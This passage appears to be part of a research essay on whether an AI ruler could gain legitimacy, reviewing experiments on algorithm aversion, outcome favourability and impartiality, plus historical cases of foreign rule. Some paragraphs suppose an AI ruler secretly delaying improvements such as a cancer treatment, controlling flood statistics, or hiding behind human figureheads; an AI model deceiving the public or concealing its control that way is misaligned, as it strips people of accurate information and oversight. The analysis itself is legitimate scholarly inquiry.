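Two other experiments had similar results. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. According to Engel and colleagues, the decision was whether to raffle money among participants or give it to charity, and telling participants they had a say did not explain how acceptable they found the result. In *The Importance of Input and Output Legitimacy in Democratic Governance*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019) asked people in four Western European countries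 to assess a public transport project. Engel and colleagues report that the project's cost-effectiveness mattered by far the most, though the public's role in the decision also affected approval.

Of these experiments, the transport one comes closest to testing performance legitimacy, since most people presumably want good value for money. In the Swedish experiments, a favourable outcome was whichever one the participant preferred, whether for selfish or unselfish reasons. An AI could raise everyone's income through policies that most people disliked, and it is unclear whether they would consider this a good result.

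The Swedish experiments didn't test any outrageous procedures. Few Swedes would call a decision by local experts a usurpation, even if it is less democratic than a referendum. The experiments therefore can't show that good results would compensate for a ruler whom people had never authorised and could not remove. They also measured acceptance of a single decision rather than the legitimacy of whoever made it. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the long term, even if they do little to make people accept a particular policy.

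### Paying for a say

The tax experiment described earlier measured how much tax people paid from their own money when they knew nobody would check. The 98 participants, mostly students in Trento, Italy, each owed 30 units on earnings of 100. On average, they paid about 4 units when the money went to a public body picked at random, about 8 when it went to the body that most participants approved of, and between 11 and 12 when each body received a share in proportion to its support.

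Participants would also give up an average of 4 to 5 units to have one of these arrangements instead of the random draw. How much they would give up depended largely on whether they expected to like the result. Engel and colleagues asked participants which three bodies they thought would be most popular. The estimates imply that someone who approved of none of those three would give up about 1 unit for a say, compared with about 5 for someone who approved of all three.

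Engel and colleagues also conclude that having a say has some effect of its own on tax payments. One of their arguments is weak. They note that the differences between the arrangements stay exactly the same after controlling for whether participants approved of the bodies they expected to be popular, but every participant made a choice under every arrangement, so controlling for a fixed characteristic of the participants could not have changed those differences. Better evidence comes from an analysis that lets the effect of having a say vary with the number of bodies a participant approved of. It implies that a say would raise payments by 4 to 5 units even for someone who approved of none, though this is an extrapolation from a small sample.

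*Voice and Punishment*, an online experiment in 50 countries, also suggests that people value having a say. Participants were considerably more willing to pay tax when they could tell the government how they would like it to spend the money. An AI ruler could easily ask every citizen for their spending preferences. But if the students in Trento are typical, people would value being asked mainly because they expected their answers to change the budget.

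### When an AI gives people what they want

There is similar evidence about decisions by machines. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 people in Germany took part in four imaginary situations in which an AI shared out work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and then learned what the AI had given them, which matched their request in half of the cases.

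A favourable outcome had a much larger effect than anything else in the experiment. On five-point scales, it raised acceptance by 0.69, trust in the AI by 0.65 and the perceived fairness of the outcome by 1.44. It also raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.83, although the AI followed the same procedure whether people won or lost. In the EU budget experiment, people's acceptance of the same budget was 0.35 points lower when an AI, rather than politicians, had chosen it. Getting one's way therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine decides, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

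Neither a short nor a technical explanation of how the AI worked made a difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Henning and Langenbach's finding that specific reasons help, because Esch and colleagues explained only how the AI weighed requests in general.

The experiment had no human decision-maker, so it can't show whether people who lost would have been more forgiving of an official. Participants also knew they wouldn't actually lose a kindergarten place, and a bad outcome might well have a larger effect when it is real.

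### Rising expectations and misplaced credit

Even if good results earn a ruler legitimacy, the ruler could still lose it, for example because people get used to what they have. A government that ends hunger may get a lot of gratitude from people who remember being hungry and very little from their children. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington described a version of this problem in *The Third Wave* (1991). Authoritarian governments that justified themselves by their performance lost support if they failed, but they could also lose it by succeeding, because people saw less need for them once they had achieved their purpose.

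A very capable AI could keep up with rising expectations for longer than any human government. If it doubled incomes every ten years, most people would have something new to be pleased about. But they would come to expect this rate of growth, and a merely good decade would feel like a failure. Some things also can't grow with the economy. However rich a city becomes, only a few people can live on its best street. The AI might instead hold back some improvements and release them slowly, so that each year seemed better than the last. That could work, but the AI would have to hide this, and people would have good reason to be furious if they found out it had delayed a cancer treatment.

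People can also credit somebody else for good results. In China, people are generally more satisfied with the central government than with local government, even though local officials provide most of the services they use. Engel points out that the public may not notice good government. This is especially likely when a government prevents a disaster. If an AI stopped an epidemic at the first ten cases, few people would feel grateful.

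Engel expects governments to use AI for persuasion, in particular by tailoring information to each person. An AI ruler could do this itself, for example by showing each farmer how its flood defences had saved her fields. She might reasonably doubt this, though, if the same AI also controlled the flood statistics. The AI would also have trouble shifting blame. China's central government can blame a provincial official for a scandal, but an AI that made all the decisions could not blame anyone else. If it governed through human ministers, it could blame them, but they might also get the credit.

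### Losers

Better government doesn't benefit everybody equally. Engel notes that most social problems have more than one solution and that different solutions favour different groups. A more capable AI could ease this problem to some extent by making society richer, so that it could afford to compensate more people. If a new railway created enormous benefits, the AI could pay displaced homeowners several times what their houses were worth.

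But an AI ruler can't compensate everyone who loses from its decisions. Two religious communities may both want control of the same holy site, and opponents of abortion are unlikely to accept money in exchange for legalising it. These conflicts are about what people value, and an AI can't work out whose values should win just by being competent. Engel describes an experiment in which four language models faced dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice the one, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral were quite willing. Choosing which capable AI should rule would therefore also mean choosing who loses from its decisions.

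Elections make losing easier to bear because the losers might win next time. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes this reassurance as one of the advantages of democratic procedures, and raises the question of what happens if the losers never win. Marien, Kern and Muradova raise the same concern in *The Effect of Repeated Losses on Legitimacy Perceptions*. They suggest that being heard may soften one defeat, but people who lose repeatedly may conclude that the system keeps failing them.

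An AI ruler would have particular difficulty with this because it could not promise the losers a chance to replace it. It could make sure that no group lost every time, for example by tracking who had gained from past decisions and favouring the others in the next one. But a minority that disagreed with the AI's basic priorities would still have to hope that the AI changed them.

A procedure can be worthwhile even if its losers are less happy than its winners. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome*, argue that researchers should compare participatory procedures with the representative government people actually have, rather than with an ideal of how citizens ought to behave. By the same logic, an AI ruler should be judged by whether losers would accept its decisions more willingly than they accept those of existing governments. Some existing governments set a low standard, but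 losers who can vote out an elected government have a peaceful way to act on their discontent, which they would lack under an AI ruler.

### Crises and failures

Legitimacy that rests on results is weakest when results are bad, which is when a ruler most needs it. Dingxin Zhao (2009), in *The Mandate of Heaven and Performance Legitimation in Historical and Contemporary China*, argues that performance legitimacy is inherently unstable because it involves concrete promises, which can quickly cause a political crisis if broken. Voters in a democracy can blame a recession on the party in power and replace it without giving up on elections. When a ruler claims the right to rule because of good results, bad results undermine the system as well as the government.

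A sufficiently capable AI would probably face fewer crises than human governments do. It might foresee a banking collapse, or stockpile vaccines before others saw the need. But it could not prevent every earthquake, and it might face a hostile state with an AI of its own. Fewer crises could also make each one more damaging, because people who had gone thirty years without a recession would be shocked by the first. The AI would then depend on the reserve that Lipset described, and it is uncertain whether thirty good years would have built one, since some foreign rulers governed well and never built theirs.

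An algorithmic ruler could also lose legitimacy when other algorithms fail. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) tests whether they also expect other algorithms to fail. In 13 experiments, more than 3,700 participants learned about a failure by an algorithm or a person working for the government, in areas such as welfare benefits and law enforcement. They then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to fail. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. For example, if a program in one state miscalculates disability benefits, people will suspect the program in the next state more than they would suspect other clerks after one clerk's mistake.

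Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are. That may be an overgeneralisation when two programs have nothing in common, but it would be quite sensible for an AI ruler made up of many copies of one model, since the copies would probably share the same flaws. The participants judged how likely an algorithm was to make an error, not whether it had a right to govern, but the two questions are hard to separate when a ruler's claim to govern rests on its competence.

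Human governments limit this kind of damage by replacing people. After a scandal over benefits, a prime minister can dismiss the minister responsible, and the new minister gets a fresh start because she is clearly a different person. An AI ruler could replace the faulty system overnight with a better one, but citizens might see only another AI and also suspect the systems that ran the courts and hospitals.

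## Resistance to a ruler because it is not human

Some people would reject an AI ruler because it is a machine, even if it avoided such failures, explained every decision and heard every appeal. The Collective Intelligence Project came close to measuring this objection in 2026 with the question mentioned earlier, which asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence.

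These are large majorities, especially for a word as strong as "never", but it isn't obvious what respondents were assuming. A weather forecast is accurate if it matches the weather, but there is no agreed fact that a burglar's sentence should match. Someone could accept that the AI was more accurate, for instance about who will reoffend, and still expect it to hand out bad sentences. Others may not have believed that the AI was more accurate.

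At least 45% of every demographic group in the survey agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, and not "the AI, which is not affected at all". Making the AI more accurate would not address this objection, which suggests that people weren't only worried about competence.

The explanation works better for laws than for criminal sentences. Legislators pay the taxes they vote for and drive under the speed limits they set, which gives them some reason to be careful. A judge doesn't serve any part of the sentence, and courts usually remove a judge who has a personal stake in a case. Judges do live under the same criminal law and could one day be tried under it, but that seems unlikely to be why people accept them. The explanation also isn't specific to machines, since it would count against a colonial governor who goes home when his term ends.

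### The same decision under another name

A vignette experiment can separate this objection from others by changing only who made a decision and keeping its content, the reasons for it and the right of appeal the same. If people then object more to a burglar's sentence when an AI imposes it than when a human judge does, the difference can't come from any of those three things.

Some of the experiments described earlier come close to showing resistance to a ruler because it is not human. Germans were less willing to accept an identical EU budget when they read that an AI had chosen it, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated the algorithm as less fair even after the researchers allowed for its expected accuracy. Both gaps were fairly small, as was the average aversion across tasks where the machine performed as well as the human.

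*AI Leadership* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, from two online experiments with about 300 participants each. Leaders preferred decisions by generative AI to decisions by humans when they didn't know the source, but favoured the human leaders once they did. The AI therefore lost support that its decisions had won on their merits. This suggests that an AI may struggle to become legitimate by governing well, because its subjects would always know the source.

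Even this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of not being human, because people may use the label to guess how the decision-maker will behave next time. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants in total. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to harm one person for the greater good, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Someone who objects to an AI judge for this reason would presumably object to a utilitarian human judge too, and might accept an AI that reasoned differently. The resistance that remains in these experiments therefore probably overstates how much people mind a decision-maker simply for not being human.

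### Machines without minds

People may resist machines because they think moral decisions require a mind. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this in nine studies, before most people had used a capable chatbot. In one, about 240 Americans and Canadians read about parole decisions. Half were told that a state committee of experts and community representatives made the decisions, and half that a supercomputer called CompNet did. Participants rated how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide parole on a five-point scale, averaging 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for CompNet.

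These participants never learned what the committee or the computer had decided, so they could have assumed that CompNet would decide worse. Bigman and Gray therefore specified the decision and its result in other studies. In one story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the child dies. In another, a colonel or a computer fires a missile at a terrorist in Baghdad, misses him and kills four children on their way to school. In both stories, participants found it less permissible for the computer to decide than for the human, even though both made the same choice with the same result. Bigman and Gray found the same aversion in further studies where the decision turned out well.

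Participants also rated the decision-maker's agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on one's intentions, and its experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. They apparently saw CompNet as having a moderate ability to think and almost no ability to feel. It averaged 2.73 out of 5 for agency, compared with 3.88 for the parole committee, and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.70.

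Bigman and Gray then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in permissibility goes along with these ratings. It splits the gap into three parts:

gap = part linked to agency + part linked to experience + remainder

Each linked part is the difference between human and machine on that dimension, multiplied by how strongly the dimension predicts permissibility. In the parole study, CompNet's agency rating was 1.15 points lower than the committee's, and each additional point of agency was associated with about 0.68 more points of permissibility, so agency accounts for about 0.78 points of the gap. The table gives all the estimates in points on the five-point scale, with small differences due to rounding.

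| Decision | Gap in permissibility | Linked to agency | Linked to experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Risky surgery | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 (not significant) |
| Drone strike | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 (not significant) |

For parole, the machine's supposed inability to think mattered much more than its inability to feel, and much of the gap remained unexplained. Feeling mattered more for surgery and the drone strike, but this may be because Bigman and Gray's stories described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the doctor and the colonel as having a great capacity for it. The parole study had no such description but still produced the largest gap of the three, so the wording can't explain the aversion as a whole.

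The analysis can't show that the machine's lack of a mind causes the aversion, because someone who dislikes a computer deciding on parole may rate its mind lower for that reason. A better test is to change how people see the machine and check whether they accept it more. When Bigman and Gray made the machine seem more able to feel, the aversion did not shrink. Making it seem more expert reduced the aversion, but only when they made its advantage especially obvious. Limiting the machine to advice, with a human making the final decision, also reduced it.

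This suggests that an AI ruler would gain more by displaying expertise than emotion. Displaying emotion could even backfire. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* points out that people expect machines to compute and plan, so attributing agency to a machine rarely troubles them, but they see the ability to feel as a defining human trait. Citizens might find an AI cold if it announced a flood's death toll without emotion, but creepy if it said it was grieving.

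Most people would probably rate a current AI's ability to think much higher than people rated that of a supercomputer shown in a picture in 2018. If a lack of agency was a large part of the reason for resistance, acceptance should have risen since then. It may have, but the 2026 figures on sentencing and lawmaking suggest that much resistance remains.

### Preferring a human boss

One explanation from leadership research is the "mere human effect", in which people prefer a human leader primarily because the leader is human. In the study that proposed it, participants worked for a simulated company whose leader faced a moral dilemma. The leader was either an algorithm, a human, or a human known to be humble. Participants led by the algorithm considered the decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate, and were less willing to accept it. Because the humble human did no better than the ordinary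 one, the researchers concluded that people preferred human leaders for being human rather than for having particular moral values.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Humility is only one virtue, and people may already assume that an ordinary boss has some conscience, so hearing that he is humble may add little. A boss known to be cruel would be a better test. If people still preferred him to the algorithm, it would be hard to find a reason other than his being human. The experiment was also small, with fewer than 180 participants, none of whom had any say over the decision.

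Other research on managers has found less resistance. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three worked under a manager presented as either human or AI, who then picked the best performer for an extra award. Participants showed no strong preference for either at first, but their views changed notably once they knew who had won. They knew what kind of manager they had and couldn't overrule its choice, so those with an AI manager were in roughly the position of people ruled by an AI. But a manager who gives out one award has far less power than Bigman and Gray's machines, which made life-and-death decisions.

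HKUST's *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025) suggests that the need for empathy also matters. Where a job requires little empathy, an AI manager can win as much trust as a human one by being reliable and competent. Employees still said that, in general, they would prefer an empathetic manager. Governments do both kinds of work. Most people only want the passport office to renew their passports, but after a mine collapses they expect the head of government to visit the victims' families. An AI could handle the passports and leave the visit to a human figurehead, but the families might not value his sympathy if he had no power to make the mine safer.

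### Credit for being impartial

Being non-human can also be an advantage, because people may see an AI as more impartial. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager made the hiring decision and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7% chose the human manager for their own application.

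Participants seem to have had a selfish reason for this. They thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the human, and one of them complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Some of the preference for human decision-makers may therefore be a preference for people one can influence. That is a poor basis for opposing machines in general, because if everyone can charm the official, only the most charming gain an advantage.

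Claudy and colleagues then told 369 other people that the human was biased and the AI was not. Participants imagined decisions about a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan. 63% chose the human when the bias favoured them, but only 19% did when it worked against them. When they didn't know whom it would favour, 63% chose the AI. This last result is the most relevant to government, because a citizen choosing a system for the next thirty years can't know whom its officials will favour. But participants could not choose an impartial human, so choosing the AI may only show that they disliked bias.

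In a third experiment, participants imagined that people in their industry looked down on them, and 41.4% chose an interview with an AI, compared with 19.3% of those who imagined that their industry respected them. Even among those who expected contempt, most still wanted the human interviewer. (Nobody had told them outright that the interviewer was biased.)

Expecting discrimination has a similar effect in medicine. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, asked people to imagine having severe COVID-19 symptoms and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients got priority and one where an algorithm did. Some participants first read about real inequalities in who was catching the disease or dying from it.

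In the first American study, reading about racial inequality moved Black participants from 2.02 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant definitely choosing the algorithm. This put them near the midpoint, so their aversion had roughly disappeared. White participants moved only from 2.06 to 2.40. In Singapore, information about class inequality affected students who placed themselves lower on the social ladder but not those who placed themselves higher. One reason may be that the information weakened doctors' authority. In another of the studies, Black participants agreed less that, for example, patients have a duty to obey doctors, and this was associated with a stronger preference for the algorithm.

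These effects were modest. When participants had to pick one hospital, the information raised the share who chose the algorithm from 19% to 26%, so about three quarters still chose the doctor. The first study also told participants that white doctors tend to underdiagnose Black patients, a strong hint to prefer the algorithm. Two later studies left this out and found smaller effects, but a third that kept it also found a smaller effect, so the hint may not explain the difference. In all of these studies, participants knew whether a doctor or an algorithm would make the decision and could choose the hospital, but they would have had no say in the decision itself.

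Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with 961 participants in settings that included healthcare and recruitment. People preferred algorithms more when they attributed inequality to external causes. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, found that parents thought algorithms were fairer than traditional ways of allocating school resources.

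People whom human officials treat badly might therefore be the first to support an AI ruler, though many of them may prefer better human officials. In research on public administration, members of racial minorities preferred an official from a minority group to an AI, and had no clear preference between an AI and an official from outside their group. A government that hired more minority officials could remove much of the AI's appeal.

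An AI's reputation for impartiality may also be easy to lose. In an experiment about loans, people considered identical predictions less fair and harder to interpret when they thought a statistical model, rather than a human analyst, had made them. The gap in perceived fairness tended to widen when the predictions were biased. Perhaps people feel more cheated by a biased machine because impartiality was their main reason for accepting it.

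### Better offers from a machine

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, doubt that people object to machines as such. They argue that many earlier experiments gave participants too little information about the algorithm, or less than about the human, so participants relied on their assumption that the algorithm was worse. Bigman and Gray's surgery story arguably has this problem, since it described only the doctor as compassionate.

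Participants in the experiments compared a human expert with an algorithm, given the same facts about each. Each could offer high or low benefits, and could either make the final decision or leave it to the participant. For a stock market investment, the benefit was an expected profit of 3% or 21%. Participants marked their choice from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), with 4 meaning no preference.

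The average was 3.75, which doesn't differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. Participants averaged 6.20 when only the algorithm offered the high profit and 1.78 when only the human did. These scores are about equally far from the two ends of the scale, so people were about as willing to choose a machine as a person for the higher profit. Having the final say made a small difference, but no significant difference when Schaap and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real £1 to invest.

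The results differed in a third experiment, where the expert or the algorithm picked a partner for a date with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Control now mattered somewhat more than accuracy, and participants slightly preferred the human overall, with an average of 3.50. When neither option left them the final say, they leaned towards the human by almost a point, with an average of 3.11. That combination is the closest to the position of people under a ruler they can't overrule.

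The findings support Schaap and colleagues' view that there is no general aversion to machines, but they don't show that being non-human never matters. The benefits were so unequal that few people would turn down the better offer, at seven times the profit, because of who was making it. Participants were also deciding about their own money or evening, while a ruler decides for everyone.

Some government decisions are like choosing an investment, because almost everybody prefers more growth to less. Others, such as how children should be educated or when life begins, are more like choosing a date, because people disagree about what a good result would be and care about deciding for themselves. An AI ruler might therefore meet little resistance over economic policy and a great deal over schools. Resistance would also depend on what people compared the AI with. People living under a dictator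 would have less to lose by switching, because a dictator gives them no more control than an AI would.

Redistributing income is a moral decision as well as a financial one. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* covers an online experiment in which a human or an AI redistributed two players' earnings from three tasks. People tended to choose the AI as the decision-maker, but they were happier with decisions by humans, and they knew which was deciding. So people could vote for an AI to redistribute income and then be disappointed by its decisions, even if their opinion of machines had not changed in the meantime.

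### When nobody knows that the author is an AI

An AI has done best when people did not know they were judging an AI's work. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had groups of four play an investment game. Players started with unequal sums of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which then grew. A rule determined each player's share of the fund. Humans had designed some of the rules, and an AI had designed another by learning what players would vote for.

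The AI's rule depended on the fraction of their money that players contributed, so someone who contributed all 4 of her coins counted as more generous than someone who contributed 5 out of 10. The rule gave very little to players who kept most of their money. After trying the AI's rule and a rival, players voted on which to use in a further round, and a majority chose the AI's.

This is impressive evidence that an AI can find policies people like, even on a question as divisive as redistribution, but we can infer little from it about whether they would accept an AI as a ruler. The players didn't know that an AI had designed the winning rule, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that they might have preferred a human-designed rule if they had known. The players also kept the final vote, like citizens who approve a law in a referendum without asking who drafted it.

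Tessler and colleagues found something similar with political arguments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on public questions, and an AI combined these into a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Members criticised the draft and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, though the mediators were ordinary participants and a professional might have done better. Again, people didn't know which statement a machine had written. They also decided for themselves which statement to endorse, and the statements were not binding.

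The Collective Intelligence Project asked openly about a similar use of AI. Of its respondents, 38.0% said that AI should look for common ground whenever this might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground it found.

An AI that drafts laws for a human parliament could keep both advantages from these experiments, anonymity and a human vote, because few voters ask who wrote a clause and parliament still has to pass it. An AI ruler's decisions would by definition not need a human vote, and the AI could stay anonymous only by governing through humans who pretended to be in charge.

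## What rule by foreigners shows

No society has lived under an AI ruler, so nobody knows whether decades of good government would weaken the objection that the ruler is not human. Foreign rule is probably the nearest historical case, since people have often rejected foreign rulers for being foreign as well as for how they governed. The analogy is limited because foreign rulers were human and would eventually retire or die.

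### Hechter's argument

*Alien Rule* (2013), a book by the American sociologist Michael Hechter, makes the most direct case that foreign rulers can win over the people they govern. In *Legitimating Alien Rule*, a talk on the same subject, Hechter argues that foreign rulers can become legitimate to the extent that they govern effectively and fairly. They govern effectively if people have a growing economy and plenty of "culturally appropriate collective goods", and fairly if they follow the standards of procedural justice, which Tyler studied in police and courts.

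In the terms used earlier, Hechter thinks output and throughput legitimacy can be enough without much input legitimacy. Scharpf denied this for constitutional democracies. If Hechter is right, this matters for AI because good results and fair treatment are what a capable AI could most plausibly offer.

Hechter's condition that the goods be "culturally appropriate" matters because an occupier might build excellent schools that teach only in the occupier's language, and parents might see them as an attack on their children's identity. An AI could perhaps meet this condition better than a colonial official who never learned the local language. But the condition also makes Hechter's thesis harder to refute, because after any revolt a defender can say that the goods were not appropriate enough.

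Many people assume that discontent with foreign rule is close to universal. *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (Hechter 2009) notes that this would explain why there is no international market in governance, where a badly run country could hire another, such as Denmark, to collect its taxes. Another possible explanation is that such a contract would be very hard to enforce, because a government may not be able to dismiss a foreign power that controls its police.

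### Outsiders by invitation

Some medieval Italian cities got around this problem by hiring foreigners to govern them. In the late twelfth century, when rival families were fighting for control of Genoa, the Genoese began to hire a podestà, a magistrate from another city who governed them for about a year. Nobody would have trusted a member of one Genoese family to judge the others fairly. Being foreign was part of what qualified the podestà, because he belonged to none of the rival families.

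The Genoese also made sure that the podestà remained an outsider. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how the podestà brought his own judges and about twenty soldiers, could not marry or do business in the city, and had to leave when his term ended. Greif argues that this small force could tip the balance in favour of any family that came under attack, but was too weak to seize the city.

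This resembles the finding that people who expect bias from human officials become more willing to let an algorithm decide. But the podestà was acceptable not only as a foreigner with a reputation for impartiality. He also had input legitimacy, because the Genoese had chosen him and knew when he would leave. We can therefore infer little from his success about how people would receive a foreigner whom nobody invited.

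Hechter's second example is the Chinese Maritime Customs Service. It began in 1854, when rebels held the walled city of Shanghai and foreign consuls arranged for foreigners to help collect duties owed to the Qing government. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, ran the Service from 1863 until the early twentieth century. Foreigners held most senior posts, but Hart insisted they were employees of the Chinese government. The Service had a reputation for honesty, gave the government a large and dependable income, and outlasted the Qing dynasty by nearly four decades.

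This is good evidence that a government will keep useful foreign officials, but weaker evidence about what ordinary Chinese people thought. Foreign powers had imposed low tariffs on China by treaty after defeating it in war, and they would have objected to abolishing the Service. Many Chinese nationalists saw the Service as a humiliation, however honest its accounts were. It also mostly applied rules that others had made, which puts it in the middle of the scale of machine authority set out earlier, well short of a ruler.

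### Taiwan and Korea

Japan's colonies are a better test, because the Japanese actually ruled them. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Both colonies had foreign rulers from the same country, so foreignness alone can't explain why Koreans resisted more. In March 1919, huge demonstrations for independence spread across Korea, and Japanese forces violently suppressed them. The Taiwanese fought the Japanese fiercely at first, but by the 1920s their best-known political campaign was a series of petitions for their own parliament.

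In a 2009 article, Hechter, Ioana Emy Matesan and Chris Hale attributed the difference to how Japan governed. Japan offered Taiwan's local elites more opportunities and treated the population more fairly, so fewer people had a reason to lead or join a nationalist movement.

However, Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, so Koreans had a state of their own to want back, while Taiwan had been a frontier province of the Qing empire. Colonial police also closely watched the Taiwanese and held groups of households responsible for one another's conduct, so fear may explain some of the calm. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

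Later events in Taiwan support Hechter's case. Chinese Nationalist officials took over the island in October 1945, and many Taiwanese welcomed them. By February 1947 corruption and economic chaos had helped provoke an uprising, and the government's troops killed thousands of people. Shared nationality did not protect a bad government from revolt. It may not even have made the new rulers seem like natives, since many Taiwanese came to regard them as outsiders too.

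### Self-determination

The obvious objection is that people want to be governed by their own, even if they are governed worse. Manuel Quezon, who led the campaign for Philippine independence, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. If most people felt as he did, effective and fair government would not be enough to make them accept rule by outsiders.

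Quezon's stated reason was that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. This is an objection to rulers whom people can't remove, so it would apply to a native dictator but not to a foreign manager on a one-year contract. Britain hired a Canadian, Mark Carney, to run the Bank of England in 2013 without much talk of lost sovereignty. But Quezon's remark surely expressed national pride as well, and that pride would have remained even if the Americans had offered to leave on request.

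*Conclusion*, the final chapter of Hechter's book (2014), traces this feeling to the liberal idea that individuals have a right to determine their own lives. This idea began to undermine foreign rule in the seventeenth century, and since the American and French revolutions people have extended the right to whole nations. Hechter concedes that the record of foreign rulers has often been lamentable.

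The dates are a problem for his argument. Genoa hired its foreign magistrates some six hundred years before those revolutions, so its success may not be repeatable now that people believe in national self-determination. An AI might face a similar norm that humans should be ruled by humans. The Collective Intelligence Project's results on lawmaking suggest that many people already believe something close to this.

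Critics can also object to the choice of cases. In the first two, Chinese and Genoese authorities employed the foreigners and could in principle have done without them. Taiwan is the only case where foreigners took over a whole society by force. Japan's rule there ended because Japan lost a world war, so we don't know whether the Taiwanese would have gone on accepting it. Hechter also applies his theory to companies, university departments and families run by outsiders, but an employee who dislikes her new foreign owners can look for another job.

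It is hard to tell how much foreignness itself matters, because foreign rulers have usually also been conquerors and have often sent the country's wealth home, which gave people other good reasons to hate them. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016), co-written with Hechter, notes that there is little empirical evidence even for the common belief that foreign rulers lack legitimacy.

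Research on the French empire suggests that political exclusion was an important cause of resistance to foreign rule. According to the political scientist Lawrence, colonial subjects sought further integration and reform where France granted them political rights. Nationalism was neither the only nor the main form of opposition to colonial rule. If people will accept a foreign ruler who lets them take part in government, an AI might reduce resistance by giving them real influence over its decisions.

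Lawrence also found that mass nationalist protest occurred only when and where something had disrupted French authority. People may therefore tolerate a foreign ruler for years without accepting its right to rule, and protest once the ruler looks weak. An AI whose control never faltered might never face such protests, and observers could easily mistake the lack of protest for legitimacy.

### Sabotage in occupied France

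Foreign rulers have often governed through local people, partly in the hope of provoking less resistance. Occupied France seemed to offer an unusually clean test of whether this works. After defeating France in 1940, Germany occupied the north and west directly and left most of the south to a French government based at Vichy, with a demarcation line between the two zones.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated this line as a natural experiment. They argued that its exact route was locally arbitrary, so chance decided which zone a nearby commune (the smallest unit of French local government) fell in. If so, communes just north and just south of the line should have differed only in who governed them, and any sudden change in resistance at the line must have come from the type of rule. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

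They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attributed this to co-optation, since groups with a share of power had less reason to fight. Violent resistance was higher where the Vichy regime had excluded the dominant groups.

But the Germans did not draw the line at random. *Lines of Demarcation* (Kocher and Monteiro 2016) shows that Hitler gave his generals guidelines for the armistice three days before the two sides met to discuss it. Only one concerned the shape of the occupied zone, and it required that certain connections across France stay in German hands. Kocher and Monteiro argue convincingly that these were railways. Near the line, the German side had 2.5 to 4 times as much double-track railway as the Vichy side.

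The Resistance had good reason to attack these main lines, because the German army used them to move troops and supplies. Only 17% of communes in the four departments that Ferwerda and Miller studied had a double-track railway, but 78% of the sabotage attacks happened there, about 17 times as many per commune as elsewhere. The German side would therefore have seen more sabotage even if people had resented both governments equally.

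Kocher and Monteiro checked this by comparing similar communes. The table shows the average number of sabotage attacks per commune, based on Ferwerda and Miller's own count.

| Communes | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double-track railway, within 20 km of the line | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| No double-track railway, within 20 km | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Double-track railway, within 5 km | 3.41 | 2.33 |
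| No double-track railway, within 5 km | 0.24 | 0.03 |

None of the differences between the zones is statistically significant. The German zone has more sabotage within 5 km of the line, as Ferwerda and Miller would expect, but that comparison includes only 103 communes, 31 of them with a double-track railway.

In a 2015 reply, Ferwerda and Miller counted only attacks on railways, controlled for the total length of track in each commune, and still found more attacks in the German zone. They counted each kilometre of double-track line as two. Kocher and Monteiro object that a main line across France was far more than twice as important as a branch line between two small towns. When Ferwerda and Miller looked at sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway alone, they found no significant difference between the zones either.

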